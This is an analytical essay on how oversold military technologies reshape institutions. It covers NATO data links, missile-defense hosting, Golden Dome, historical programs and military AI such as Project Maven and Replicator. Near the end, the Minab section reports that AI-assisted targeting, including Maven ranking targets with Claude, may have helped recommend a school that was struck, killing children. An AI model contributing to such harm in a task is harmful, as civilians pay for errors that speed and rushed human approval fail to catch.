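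To exchange data with NATO allies, a national air force had to buy Link 16 terminals and fit them to its aircraft, adopt NATO's message formats, and replace older equipment for identifying friendly planes. It also needed encryption devices and keys whose release the United States largely controls. Some of the hardest changes were to rules. Even when two headquarters have a perfect connection, one country's secrecy laws can forbid showing a report to the other's officers.

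Wartime need and a working network in Afghanistan did more to connect the allies than the 2003 policy had. National contingents arrived with separate networks, and officers in the same headquarters sometimes needed several computers to see each other's information. In 2010 the coalition began linking these networks through the Afghan Mission Network. Countries could connect their own systems if they met common standards and paid for the connection. NATO later made this arrangement permanent as Federated Mission Networking.

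Allies can share a weapon system without sharing its most valuable function. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway all operate or plan Aegis ships, but as of March 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed only Japan's as able to defend against ballistic missiles. The other navies gained from buying a very good air-defense system that is compatible with the American fleet, but they would have to pay for upgrades and interceptors to defend against ballistic missiles too.

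### Britain and Sweden

In July 2004, British ministers announced that the Royal Navy would go from 31 destroyers and frigates to 25. They also announced cuts to aircraft and infantry. They justified the smaller force by arguing that better networks would let it achieve more with fewer ships and planes, though saving money was at least as strong a motive. The cuts took effect at once, but the networks that were supposed to make up for them arrived slowly or not at all.

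The Army received Bowman, a digital radio system that gave most units secure voice communications for the first time. It is still in use because the program to replace it had problems. The more ambitious parts were less successful. Around 2010, the Army gave up its planned family of networked armored vehicles, the Future Rapid Effect System, as a single program. The Royal Air Force retired its Sentinel radar aircraft, which tracked vehicles on the ground, in 2021. In November 2024, the government announced that it would also retire Watchkeeper, the Army's surveillance drone, which had entered full service years late.

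Sweden was not in NATO, but it saw no immediate threat after the Cold War, so its commanders thought they could shrink the conscript army and put money into a "network-based defense" for the future. The procurement agency developed a common command system with Swedish and American companies and demonstrated it in 2005 and 2006. Soon afterward, the armed forces dropped the overall plan and moved its useful parts into ordinary projects. By then, most of the old army was gone. Sweden had disbanded its regiment on Gotland, an island in the middle of the Baltic, in 2005 and did not re-establish it until 2018.

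Swedish fighters had used an excellent national data link since the 1980s, but it didn't connect with NATO's. The Gripen fighters that Sweden sent to the Libya campaign in 2011 carried NATO's Link 16, but at first their crews lacked full access to the alliance's classified networks and encryption keys because Sweden was not a member. For a small air force, technical quality can matter less than having the same equipment and permissions as the Americans.

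### Four decisions about hosting

Hosting ties allies together most visibly, because it puts foreign equipment and usually foreign soldiers in a particular town.

| Host | Equipment | Accepted | Operating from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | SM-3 interceptors on land | 2010 | 2016 | Russian objections |
| Poland | SM-3 interceptors on land | 2008, for an earlier plan | 2024 | Change of plan, then construction delays |
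| South Korea | One THAAD battery | 2016 | 2017 | Chinese economic retaliation |
| Japan | SM-3 interceptors at two land sites | 2017 | Never | Falling rocket boosters |

Poland is the best evidence that a country hosting a weapon may care little about how well it works. In 2008 its government agreed to take ten long-range interceptors of a type that had not yet flown. They were meant to stop Iranian missiles, which hardly worried Poles. In return, the United States promised Poland a Patriot battery and closer security ties. President Barack Obama replaced the plan with one based on the SM-3 in September 2009. He announced the change on the seventieth anniversary of the Soviet invasion of Poland, and many Poles took it as a sign of weaker American commitment. Poland then accepted the new site, which was also meant to defend against Iran. The Poles wanted a permanent American base to deter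 Russia, and they have had one since construction finished, about five years late.

The same base makes Poland a more likely target. Russian officials have long argued that the launchers could fire cruise missiles, which the United States denies, and in November 2024 Russia's Foreign Ministry listed the Polish site among its priority targets. Spain also hosts missile defense but is less exposed. Four American destroyers have been based at Rota since 2014 and 2015, and the Navy estimates that they provide as much presence in the Mediterranean as ten ships based on the American east coast. That frees about six ships for other work, so the clearest benefit in this case goes to the United States.

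South Korea suffered the most after agreeing in July 2016 to host a battery of THAAD, an American system that intercepts missiles late in their flight. From its site in the southeast, the battery can protect American bases and the port of Busan, but Seoul is out of range. China objected that the battery's radar could observe Chinese territory and weaken China's nuclear deterrent. Two radars of the same type were already operating in Japan, so the change was smaller than Beijing suggested, although a radar in South Korea might detect some Chinese launches earlier.

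China never formally announced sanctions, but its travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. Citing fire safety, inspectors closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the Korean company that had given up a golf course for the battery. The United States offered no compensation, and in April 2017 President Trump said that South Korea should pay $1 billion for the system. China and South Korea reconciled that October, after South Korea said it had no plans to accept more THAAD batteries, join an American missile defense network, or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. China had failed to get the battery removed but had obtained a public limit on the alliance.

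Japan's plan failed over a more local problem. In 2017 the government had chosen two coastal sites for land-based Aegis, partly to relieve its destroyers of constant patrols. Residents near one site lost confidence after learning that officials had miscalculated the height of nearby mountains. Near the other, the ministry had assured residents that spent boosters would fall inside a military training area. Engineers could not guarantee this without a redesign that might take ten years and cost almost $2 billion, so Defense Minister Taro Kono stopped the project in June 2020.

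After cancelling its planned land-based missile defense sites, Japan decided to put the radars it had ordered on two large new ships, which will cost more than the land sites. The cancellation also helped the ruling party open a debate about missiles that could strike an enemy's launchers. Japan adopted a policy of acquiring such missiles in December 2022, mainly because the Chinese and North Korean arsenals were growing.

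### When the interceptors ran short

Supporters of these arrangements say they reassure allies by making American promises tangible. Critics say they make allies dependent on decisions made in Washington. Heavy use of interceptors in the wars of 2025 and 2026 tested both views in the case of the Patriot, which worked well by then.

In July 2025 the United States told Switzerland that its Patriot systems would arrive late because Ukraine had priority. By the following year Ukraine was itself waiting. In April 2026 American officials warned European governments that the war with Iran would delay some weapons already under contract. According to the Associated Press' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026), an American defense official and a NATO official feared that the shortage of Patriot missiles left NATO countries vulnerable to a Russian attack.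 Hosting an American base did not give Poland priority either. In October a Polish general, Ireneusz Nowak, said of his country's newest Patriot missiles that "they're going to be delayed for sure", in Reuters' *Patriot interceptor deliveries to Poland will be delayed, top general says* (2026).

The shortage is worst for the PAC-3, the version that destroys ballistic missiles by hitting them directly. The United States is delaying PAC-3 deliveries to Ukraine while still sending older Patriot missiles, according to a NATO source cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. delays PAC-3 missile deliveries to Ukraine while continuing older Patriot supplies* (2026). Europe can't fill the gap quickly. Germany has ordered 600 of the older PAC-2 missiles from European production, but they won't ease Ukraine's shortage until 2027, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine faces another year of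 critical Patriot interceptor shortages* (2026).

RBC-Ukraine's *Patriot missiles for Ukraine delayed, US ambassador to NATO reveals why* reported that in September the American ambassador to NATO blamed the delay on a worldwide lack of production capacity. Two months later, i24NEWS's *Hegseth stalls delivery of 60 Patriot interceptors bought by Ukraine's allies* (2026) relayed a press report that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth was holding up missiles that other countries had bought for Ukraine. At roughly $4 million each, the 60 interceptors would be worth about $240 million. Ukrainian officials feared that Washington wanted leverage to force a quick peace deal. The evidence for that motive is thin, and the shortage is real, but Washington still chooses who has to wait.

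The United States can also come to depend on an ally that has factories. Japan makes Patriot interceptors under license, and in 2025, after loosening its export rules again, it delivered some to the United States to refill American stocks. In October 2026 the two governments agreed to jointly produce air-to-air missiles in Japan, according to ABC News' *US and Japan agree to establish missile-production facility* (2026).

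On this record, the case for reassurance is strongest where the benefit comes from the presence of American troops, as in Poland. The critics are right about anything that needs steady resupply or American permission. Better performance doesn't end that dependence and probably increases it, because missiles that work are in greater demand.

### Canada and Golden Dome

Canada and the United States have shared responsibility for warning of an attack since 1958 through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), but in 2005 Canada declined to join in shooting down ballistic missiles. Separate commands therefore handle warning and interception. In Breaking Defense's *Canada is still interested in Golden Dome* (2026), Glen VanHerck, a former head of NORAD, says he would have tracked a North Korean missile as commander of the joint organization, then had to "change hats" and fire on it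 as commander of a purely American one.

When Trump announced Golden Dome in May 2025, he said Canada had asked to take part. He soon put the price of joining at $61 billion, and later at $71 billion, the figure the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites. That July, Canada's defense minister lifted all restrictions on air and missile defense. A specialist named Fergusson told a Canadian House of Commons committee that he was puzzled because he knew of no restrictions on air defense. He assumed the government was signaling interest in Golden Dome.

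Prime Minister Mark Carney said early in 2026 that Canada would willingly take part if the project served the country's interests, and his defense department said talks were "ongoing". VanHerck thinks Canada's biggest contribution would be territory, because the shortest routes for Russian, Chinese and North Korean missiles cross the Arctic. Eric Sauve, a consultant to the Canadian defense department, worried that Canada would simply receive a bill for a system that was "99 percent US industry", much the same outcome that Heseltine had tried to avoid in 1985.

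Relations have since worsened. In May 2026 the Pentagon suspended a joint defense board that had existed since 1940, and in November it accused Canada of falling short as a credible partner, according to ABC News' *Pentagon sharply rebukes Canada over defense spending* (2026). It also criticized Ottawa for reviewing its order of 88 F-35 fighters. One American missile defense expert had listed the jets among Canada's possible contributions to Golden Dome. Canada's defense minister, David McGuinty, replied, "We don't report to the United States," according to Gillies (2026), in *Canada's defense minister says his country answers to no one in Washington*. New limits on contacts between the two militaries do not affect defense and intelligence sharing, according to Caputo (2026), in *The Pentagon's case for Canada to "get serious" on defense*. Canada has not announced an agreement to join Golden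 Dome.

Other governments are involved less directly. Japan's work on the Glide Phase Interceptor would suit Golden Dome, whose targets include hypersonic weapons. Trump has also tied Golden Dome to his demands for Greenland, a Danish territory, and criticized Canada, which he said opposed the system's use.

Canada is meanwhile buying much of what it could contribute to Golden Dome. It plans to spend about $28 billion over two decades on modernizing NORAD, including long-range Arctic radars based on Australian technology. Carney committed 6 billion Canadian dollars to the radars, according to Global News. The first are due in Ontario in 2029, and Canada would need them to watch for bombers and cruise missiles even if Golden Dome never flew an interceptor.

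## Would the institutions have changed anyway?

Canada would need its Arctic radars even without Golden Dome. Other institutions may also have had independent reasons for changes that people credit to a promised weapon. The claim that an oversold technology changed an institution depends on four premises: there was a public promise, the technology clearly fell short of it, the institution changed in a lasting way, and the change would have been smaller or different without the promise.

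This fourth premise is a claim about what would have happened if nobody had made the promise, so archival evidence cannot settle it directly. If it is false, the promise and the change merely happened at about the same time, and the whole argument fails.

Historians have to test the fourth premise indirectly, by asking what other pressures favored the same changes and how much they would have changed alone. For SDI, a rough baseline is the $1 billion or so a year that the Pentagon was already spending on the research the program absorbed. SDI soon cost about $3 billion a year, so Reagan's promise can account for at most two-thirds of that money, and probably less, since some of the research would have grown anyway. The separate agency is easier to credit to the promise, because several services and offices had previously divided the work.

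### Threats and the civilians who respond to them

A foreign threat is the simplest alternative explanation. The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, developed it from the history of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that military organizations avoid change because it brings uncertainty. When a rival grows stronger or defeat looks likelier, civilian leaders force a change, with help from a "maverick" officer willing to break with his colleagues. In Posen's account, British air defense improved because civilians intervened, while the French army, left to itself, relied on the fortifications of the Maginot Line.

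His theory fits the origins of several of the American programs. McNamara imposed the barrier on reluctant generals, Reagan announced SDI, and Rumsfeld created the Office of Force Transformation. The theory fits later events less well. The Soviet collapse removed the danger SDI was meant to counter, but funding for missile defense held steady. The Air Force reorganized around guided bombs in the 1990s, after its most powerful opponent had disappeared. Iraq's Scuds and North Korea's rockets were real new dangers that explain regional defenses well, but they do not explain as well why work on a national defense continued in the early 1990s, when no hostile country except the nuclear powers of the Cold War had a missile that could reach the United States.

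Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, tested theories of doctrinal change on the U.S. Army and Marine Corps from 1945 to 2001. The Army changed its doctrine five times in those years, only once during wartime. Gallo concluded that civilian intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for doctrinal change. President John F. Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for guerrilla wars and mostly failed, whereas the Army had begun reorganizing for nuclear war in the 1950s on its own initiative.

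### Budgets that rise and fall

When Congress increases defense spending, most programs grow, so people may credit a program's promise for growth that would have happened anyway. SDI began during Reagan's military buildup, and the Army started Future Combat Systems as spending rose after 2001. A fair test compares a program's growth with that of the whole defense budget. In fiscal 2002, funding for missile defense rose from under $5 billion to nearly $8 billion, while the overall defense budget grew by less than a tenth. The budget cycle can't explain an increase that large. The jump probably came from the new administration's decision, based largely on a promise, to build a national missile defense.

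Budget cuts can also lead to change. Gallo expects a service that is losing money to innovate to justify its share of the budget, and he finds that the Army did so in the 1950s. But other scholars expect lean years to discourage new ideas, because a service has less money for exercises and war games. If both growth and decline can explain a reorganization, the budget alone is weak evidence of why it happened.

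### What working technology explains

For precision strike, the best rival explanation is that institutions changed because part of the technology worked, rather than because it was oversold. *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes, 2004) dates the main innovations to 1973–1986, before American officials talked much about a revolution. By 1994, at least five Pentagon task forces were studying revolutions in military affairs. Tomes found that throughout the 1990s the rhetoric still outpaced changes in organization, and that the debate did not greatly change what the services could do. One reason was that budgets were falling, so leaders who called one of their programs unsuitable for the new era might simply have lost it.

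That decade is evidence against giving promises too much credit for institutional change. Almost everyone in the Pentagon had heard the promise of a revolution, but the changes that lasted, such as planning by how many targets each sortie could hit, came mostly from bombs that already worked.

Working technology isn't enough to change an institution either, as French radar shows. Pierre David and other French researchers experimented between the wars with detecting aircraft by radio. Britain turned similar work into Chain Home, a network of radar stations linked to its air defenses, but France built nothing comparable. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023), Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo blame French leaders for failing to choose one line of development and fit it into their ideas about warfare. Money went to scattered projects, and talented people left for private companies.

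In a book on the same subject, the three credit Britain's success to flexible institutions and a close group of officers and scientists who shared a vision of air defense. Heather Venable, who reviewed the book in Air University Press' *Information in War*, thought its general lesson about open debate was hard to dispute, since few people would deny that technology benefits from experimentation. She also found little evidence for its claim that the U.S. Air Force adopted a computerized air defense system because, as a new service, it was more open to new missions. Historians can easily call an institution open after they know it succeeded. Posen also explains the same British success by civilian intervention, so we can't use the case to choose between the two explanations.

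Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a country needs enough money and enough capacity to change how its forces recruit, train and operate. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, aircraft carriers required so much of both that most navies turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but required less reorganization.

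Horowitz studied innovations that worked, so applying his theory to oversold ones is speculative. The theory would predict that a rich country can add missile defense fairly easily, because the program costs a lot but requires little change to most existing units. Future Combat Systems would have been harder to adopt even if the network had worked, since the Army would have had to rebuild its brigades around it.

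### Services and contractors

In *Winning the Next War*, Stephen Rosen (1994) looked for the causes of change inside the armed services. In his theory, senior officers form a new idea of what the next war will be like and how to win it. They then open a path to promotion for younger officers who practice the new way of fighting, and the change lasts because those officers eventually take command. Civilians can help senior officers who already want the change, but can't make a dissenting officer respectable among his colleagues.

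Rosen's theory would predict a short life for the Office of Force Transformation, which was led by a famous admiral but had no control over promotions. The theory is less able to explain the Missile Defense Agency, which has lasted for decades without becoming a main route to the top of any service. Presidents, members of Congress and contractors have supported the agency from outside.

The interests of services and contractors are hard to separate from promises because a service that wants money needs a reason to ask for it. Without one promise, the service might have found another and made much the same request. The fourth premise would then be false for that particular promise, although the service still needed some promise. One way to test this is to check whether the service wanted the change before the technology appeared, and whether the technology altered what it asked for.

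### The pentomic division

The Army of the 1950s had a strong motive to look for a promising technology. President Dwight Eisenhower relied on long-range nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, and by 1955 the Air Force received twice as much money as the Army. General Lyman Lemnitzer wrote that year that "the very survival of the Army" was at stake. The Army shrank by 240,000 people between 1955 and 1961.

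Army leaders argued that using smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield would make ground forces essential again. In October 1956 General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's Chief of Staff, presented the pentomic division, named for its five battle groups. The groups could spread out to survive a nuclear strike and come together to attack. Taylor said the division would suit a nuclear battlefield and could still fight a conventional war. TIME's *The Pentomic Division* reported that the Army would convert all 18 of its divisions within two years.

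Tests gave little support for such confidence. In a 1955 exercise in Nevada, an armored force maneuvered about two miles from a 30-kiloton nuclear explosion, apparently without harm. But according to Gallo, a classified report called this "an unrealistic maneuver". High radiation inside the tanks had forced the commander to turn away from his objective, and the supply vehicles the force would have needed in war had not taken part. The doctrine also did not explain how defenders could use nuclear weapons against nearby attackers without destroying themselves.

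War on the Rocks dates the pentomic division to 1956–1962. The Kennedy administration wanted forces that could fight without nuclear weapons, and the Army replaced the battle groups with a more conventional structure. Because the pentomic reorganization mostly rearranged existing units, it has no cost comparable to the price of a weapon program. Its longest-lasting remnant was the Army's nuclear artillery, which stayed in service until the end of the Cold War.

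The promise of nuclear weapons on the battlefield was only one cause of the reorganization. Gallo gives equal attention to rivalry with the Air Force and the loss of money and troops, and notes that the Army was already drafting a manual on tactical nuclear weapons in 1949. *The Airborne Influence on Atomic Warfare* adds that the Army's leaders wanted an entire force light enough to travel by air. Taylor and two other influential generals, Matthew Ridgway and James Gavin, had commanded paratroopers in the Second World War. Without the promise of nuclear weapons, they might still have made the Army lighter, but they would have had much less reason to scatter every division into five groups.

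### The nuclear-powered bomber

A nuclear-powered bomber could, in theory, stay in the air for days. American work on the idea began in 1946. Two years later, a group of scientists advised that success was probable but would take about 15 years and cost well over $1 billion. By 1952 the Air Force was aiming for a first flight in 1956, according to Air Force Materiel Command, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled the planned flight tests in 1953. The research continued, and officials repeatedly changed its goals.

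The government ended the program in March 1961. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* put the total cost at $1.04 billion, close to what the scientists of 1948 had estimated. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the reactor, shared the cost almost equally. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft, which was less than the scientists had hoped for.

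The promise had produced offices, contracts and laboratories, but GAO found that about $17 million worth of the facilities had seen little or no use for their intended purpose. The program lacked a firm military requirement, and the Atomic Energy Commission complained that it would be "deplorable" to develop a reactor and then learn that nobody needed it. Long-range missiles and bombers that refueled in the air could already do much of the job. The program ended even though *Aviation Week* had falsely reported in 1958 that the Soviet Union was test-flying a nuclear bomber, which suggests that fear of a rival is not always enough to keep a program going.

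Some of the knowledge survived. The commission said that research on heat-resistant materials and radiation shielding had helped its work on reactors for space, but that nobody could calculate how much time or money this had saved.

### The Airborne Laser

The Air Force signed the main contract for the Airborne Laser in 1996. It planned to shoot down a test missile in 2002 and to have seven aircraft by about 2008. The shootdown came eight years late, and the program produced only one aircraft, at a cost of about $5 billion.

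The laser got further technically than the nuclear bomber, but it left no combat unit and no new doctrine, because commanders had no sensible way to use it. Some laser research continued at the Missile Defense Agency, which had taken over the program in 2001. The agency's survival did not depend on the laser, since it could pursue other ways of stopping missiles.

### Lasting and passing effects

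The right-hand column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that the promise made a difference. These ratings are judgments based mainly on timing, official explanations and the strength of rival causes.

| Case | Promise | Shortfall | Type of change | Duration | Evidence for the promise as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic battlefield | Automated battlefield by 1979 | Large | Mixed | Test organization since 1969 | Strong for the first offices, moderate for what lasted |
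| Precision strike | One bomb per target and quick victories | Small for accuracy, large for results | Mostly capability-driven | Since 1991 | Weak |
| Network-centric warfare | Networked forces would dominate | Large in ground war | Mixed | Office 2001–06; data links still in use | Strong for the office, weak for the links |
| Missile defense | Nuclear weapons made obsolete | Very large | Mostly promise-driven | Since 1984 | Strong for the agency's creation, moderate for its survival |
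| Nuclear-powered bomber | First nuclear flight in 1956 | Complete | Promise-driven | 1946–61 | Strong, but little remained |
| Pentomic division | Army ready for nuclear or conventional war | Probably large; never tried in war | Mostly promise-driven | 1956–62 | Moderate |
| Airborne Laser | Seven aircraft by about 2008 | Large | Promise-driven | 1996–2011 | Strong, but little remained |

Changes seem to last longer when some part of the technology is useful right away. Sensors helped at Khe Sanh, guided bombs destroyed bridges, and Link 16 helped pilots. In contrast, the nuclear-powered bomber never flew, and the Airborne Laser could not safely get near its targets. But SDI survived its first years without a usable weapon, so early usefulness can't be necessary.

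Changes also seem more likely to last when the new technology adds to what exists instead of replacing it. Missile defense grew alongside existing forces, while the pentomic structure replaced the organization of every infantry division, so its faults affected most of the Army. The Office of Force Transformation was also an addition, but it closed after five years. It had no large weapons program, so few contractors or members of Congress had reason to defend it.

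A broad goal is easier to keep than a narrow one. Officials could apply the goal of missile defense to a Soviet attack, an Iraqi Scud or a North Korean launch, but the nuclear bomber program had to produce a plane that flew on nuclear power. There were also practical alternatives to that bomber, while only a missile defense can stop a missile after launch.

These patterns are plausible, but they come from the seven cases, so the same cases can't confirm them. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those combinations, so several explanations will fit the cases equally well.

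### Why seven cases can't give a rate

The four main cases are famous because they mattered. If armed forces had oversold 100 technologies and only five had left lasting changes, a historian who knew only those five would find lasting change every time. Jensen and colleagues warn that people who study only the winners miss the lessons of the more numerous failures.

Adding three disappointing programs helps show what can go wrong, but it doesn't make the sample representative, because the rate of lasting change depends on which failures are included. All four main cases left lasting changes, which gives a rate of four in seven, or 57 percent. Including the Navy's rail gun would lower it to four in eight, and adding ten more forgotten programs would lower it to four in 18, or 22 percent.

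The table also covers only the United States, which can afford to keep a disappointing program for decades. Its audits and congressional hearings make shortfalls unusually easy to document. Britain and Sweden also cut their forces partly because they expected better networks, so the effect isn't uniquely American. But poorer countries may abandon unsuccessful programs sooner, and more secretive ones may hide them.

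To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. For example, the researcher could list every major weapon program the Pentagon started between 1980 and 2000, record what officials promised for each, and only then look for shortfalls and lasting changes.

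## Military AI: what was promised, delivered and reorganized

The American military's use of AI is too recent for anyone to know how it will turn out, so observers can record the promises now, before people remember only the famous ones. The table sorts five public claims by their status in December 2026.

| Claim | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software will pick out objects in drone video in a war zone by the end of the year | 2017 | Met |
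| One analyst will eventually do two or three times as much work | 2017 | Exceeded, judging by the speed of targeting |
| An automated database will replace the one that holds American targets | 2018 | Unmet |
| The Pentagon will field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 | 2023 | Unmet |
| AI will help American forces dominate their adversaries "in all domains" | 2026 | Not yet testable |

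The claim about dominating adversaries is the only one of the five that is about consequences. American forces have used these tools on a large scale only against Iran, and that war can't show how they would fare against China.

### Project Maven's first goal

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. That April Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a small team, soon known as Project Maven, to use software to review some of it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, said in July that algorithms would be in use in a war zone by the end of the year. He hoped that one analyst would eventually be able to review two or three times as much material.

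The team gave each company 90 days to show that its software was useful and dropped those that made no progress, according to King's *AI At War* (2023). By July the software could recognize 38 kinds of object. Cukor met his deadline, as special forces were using the software against the Islamic State before the end of the year to follow people and vehicles in video from small drones.

Work founded the team before it had any software, so expectations of what AI could do explain its creation better than working technology does. Those expectations had some basis, because the Air Force had already tried similar programs on its own video. Fear of China and Russia also played a part, as Pentagon leaders hoped that AI would offset the two countries' growing strength.

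Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which builds software for combining and analyzing data, took over as the main contractor and developed the Maven Smart System. The name "Maven" now usually refers to that system.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

CSIS, a research organization in Washington, published the fullest public description of the software, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven first combines data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models trained on labeled images then search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and buildings. When a model finds a likely match, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label.

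If the object looks worth attacking, the user can select it as a target. The software lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, sends the order and watches the result on the same screen. The officers at Nakhon Phanom who looked for truck convoys in computer printouts did part of this job by hand.

Maven later added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Analysts can ask them questions in plain English, have them look for patterns in thousands of detections, or get suggested courses of action. The model in Maven has been Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks.

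Cukor said in March 2026 that before such tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software cut collection time to a tenth and analysis time stayed the same, a 100-hour job would take 9.7 + 3 = 12.7 hours, making it about eight times as fast. Even if collection took no time, the analysis would still take 3 hours, so the job could be at most about 33 times as fast.

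An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, or fiftyfold in total if the two gains multiply. By Cukor's rough figures, a gain that large would require people to spend less time on the analysis itself, and the software would have to do that part well.

The most striking measure of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison covers a whole targeting staff rather than Cukor's single video analyst. But his goal was only a twofold or threefold improvement, so the software would exceed it even if the real saving in staff were much smaller than a hundredfold.

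### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Its tools also helped assess the damage afterward.

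American planners had kept lists of Iranian targets for decades and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, so the first day's rate of a thousand targets, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long officers considered each one. By March 11 the total had reached 5,500, an average of about 400 a day after the first day. The pace would be expected to drop like this if the first day used up many targets prepared in advance, though campaigns can slow for other reasons too.

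The tenfold figure is also hard to check because it comes without a named campaign for comparison. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied forces used an average of 593 guided weapons a day for a month. Even at four weapons per target, that is nearly 150 targets a day, and the opening days were probably busier. The real gain may be well below tenfold.

Maven still speeds up military work, and commanders clearly value that. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or even days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. But the number of targets struck, like the truck counts in Laos, measures output rather than the effect on the war.

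### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180, most of them children.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images show a wall between the two by 2016 and a play area from 2017. An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but the digital tool the analyst used was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the school as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used this outdated information to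 set the missile's coordinates.

The officers may have had reason to doubt the data. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cites sources who said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. They reportedly did so to provide targets quickly at the start of the war.

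This sequence of errors could have happened without any AI. The New York Times pointed out that an outdated map helped lead American bombs to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Officials told the newspaper in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the Minab error. A former senior defense official warned the Post against assuming that Maven was involved, since the site had probably been on a target list for years.

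Later press reports gave AI a larger role. In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), the review found that old intelligence, old satellite pictures and reliance on AI-assisted targeting had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter, names only AI in its headline, but its text also lists staffing cuts and bad intelligence among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so nobody outside the government can confirm this.

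The March and September accounts are compatible. If Maven took in the outdated entry, it could have recommended the school without malfunctioning, and the people who maintained the database would still have made the original mistake.

Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions, that people select and approve targets, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The New York Times wrote that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. A person probably approved the attack, but that doesn't show how much the software contributed, because an officer with a long ranked list and little time may approve most of what is on it.

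Speed adds to the danger even if the software makes no mistakes of its own, because a faster force can strike more targets. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 500 is out of date and gets past the checks. A force that strikes 100 targets per campaign would make this error about once every five campaigns, while one that strikes 1,000 would make it about twice per campaign. At any constant error rate, ten times as many strikes lead to about ten times as many errors, so the faster force would need checks that cut the rate to a tenth to cause no more wrongful strikes than before.

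Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Post that the biggest challenge for such systems was supplying current and accurate data. The target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. In 2018, DIA began work on an automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is years late. Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026) reports Palantir's complaint that DIA is spending heavily to build the system from scratch, with unreliable results, when it could buy a commercial one. Palantir wants the contract, so it has an interest in criticizing MARS, but the delay is real, and it left the military using a slow, old system to check targets proposed by very fast software.

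There is little evidence that AI has made strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the campaign in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found that civilian harm had increased, and found no sign that AI had reduced it. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the study can't show that the software caused the increase.

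### Replicator's two-year deadline

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a program to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems in the air, at sea and on land within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. She presented it as a way to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people.

The armed forces had received hundreds of the drones and boats by the deadline, according to most accounts. Hicks never gave a target more exact than "thousands", but that means at least 2,000, and even 900 would be less than half of that. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the systems were unreliable, that others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, and that the Pentagon had trouble finding software to control drones from different makers together. Replicator cost roughly $1 billion over two years,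 and it did get new weapons to troops faster than ordinary purchasing would have.

The Pentagon continued the effort despite the shortfall, moving it in 2025 to a new organization under Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested more than $50 billion for the group, most of it through a one-time bill like the one it proposed for Golden Dome. If Congress approved the request, the group would have about 50 times as much money as the program it replaced.

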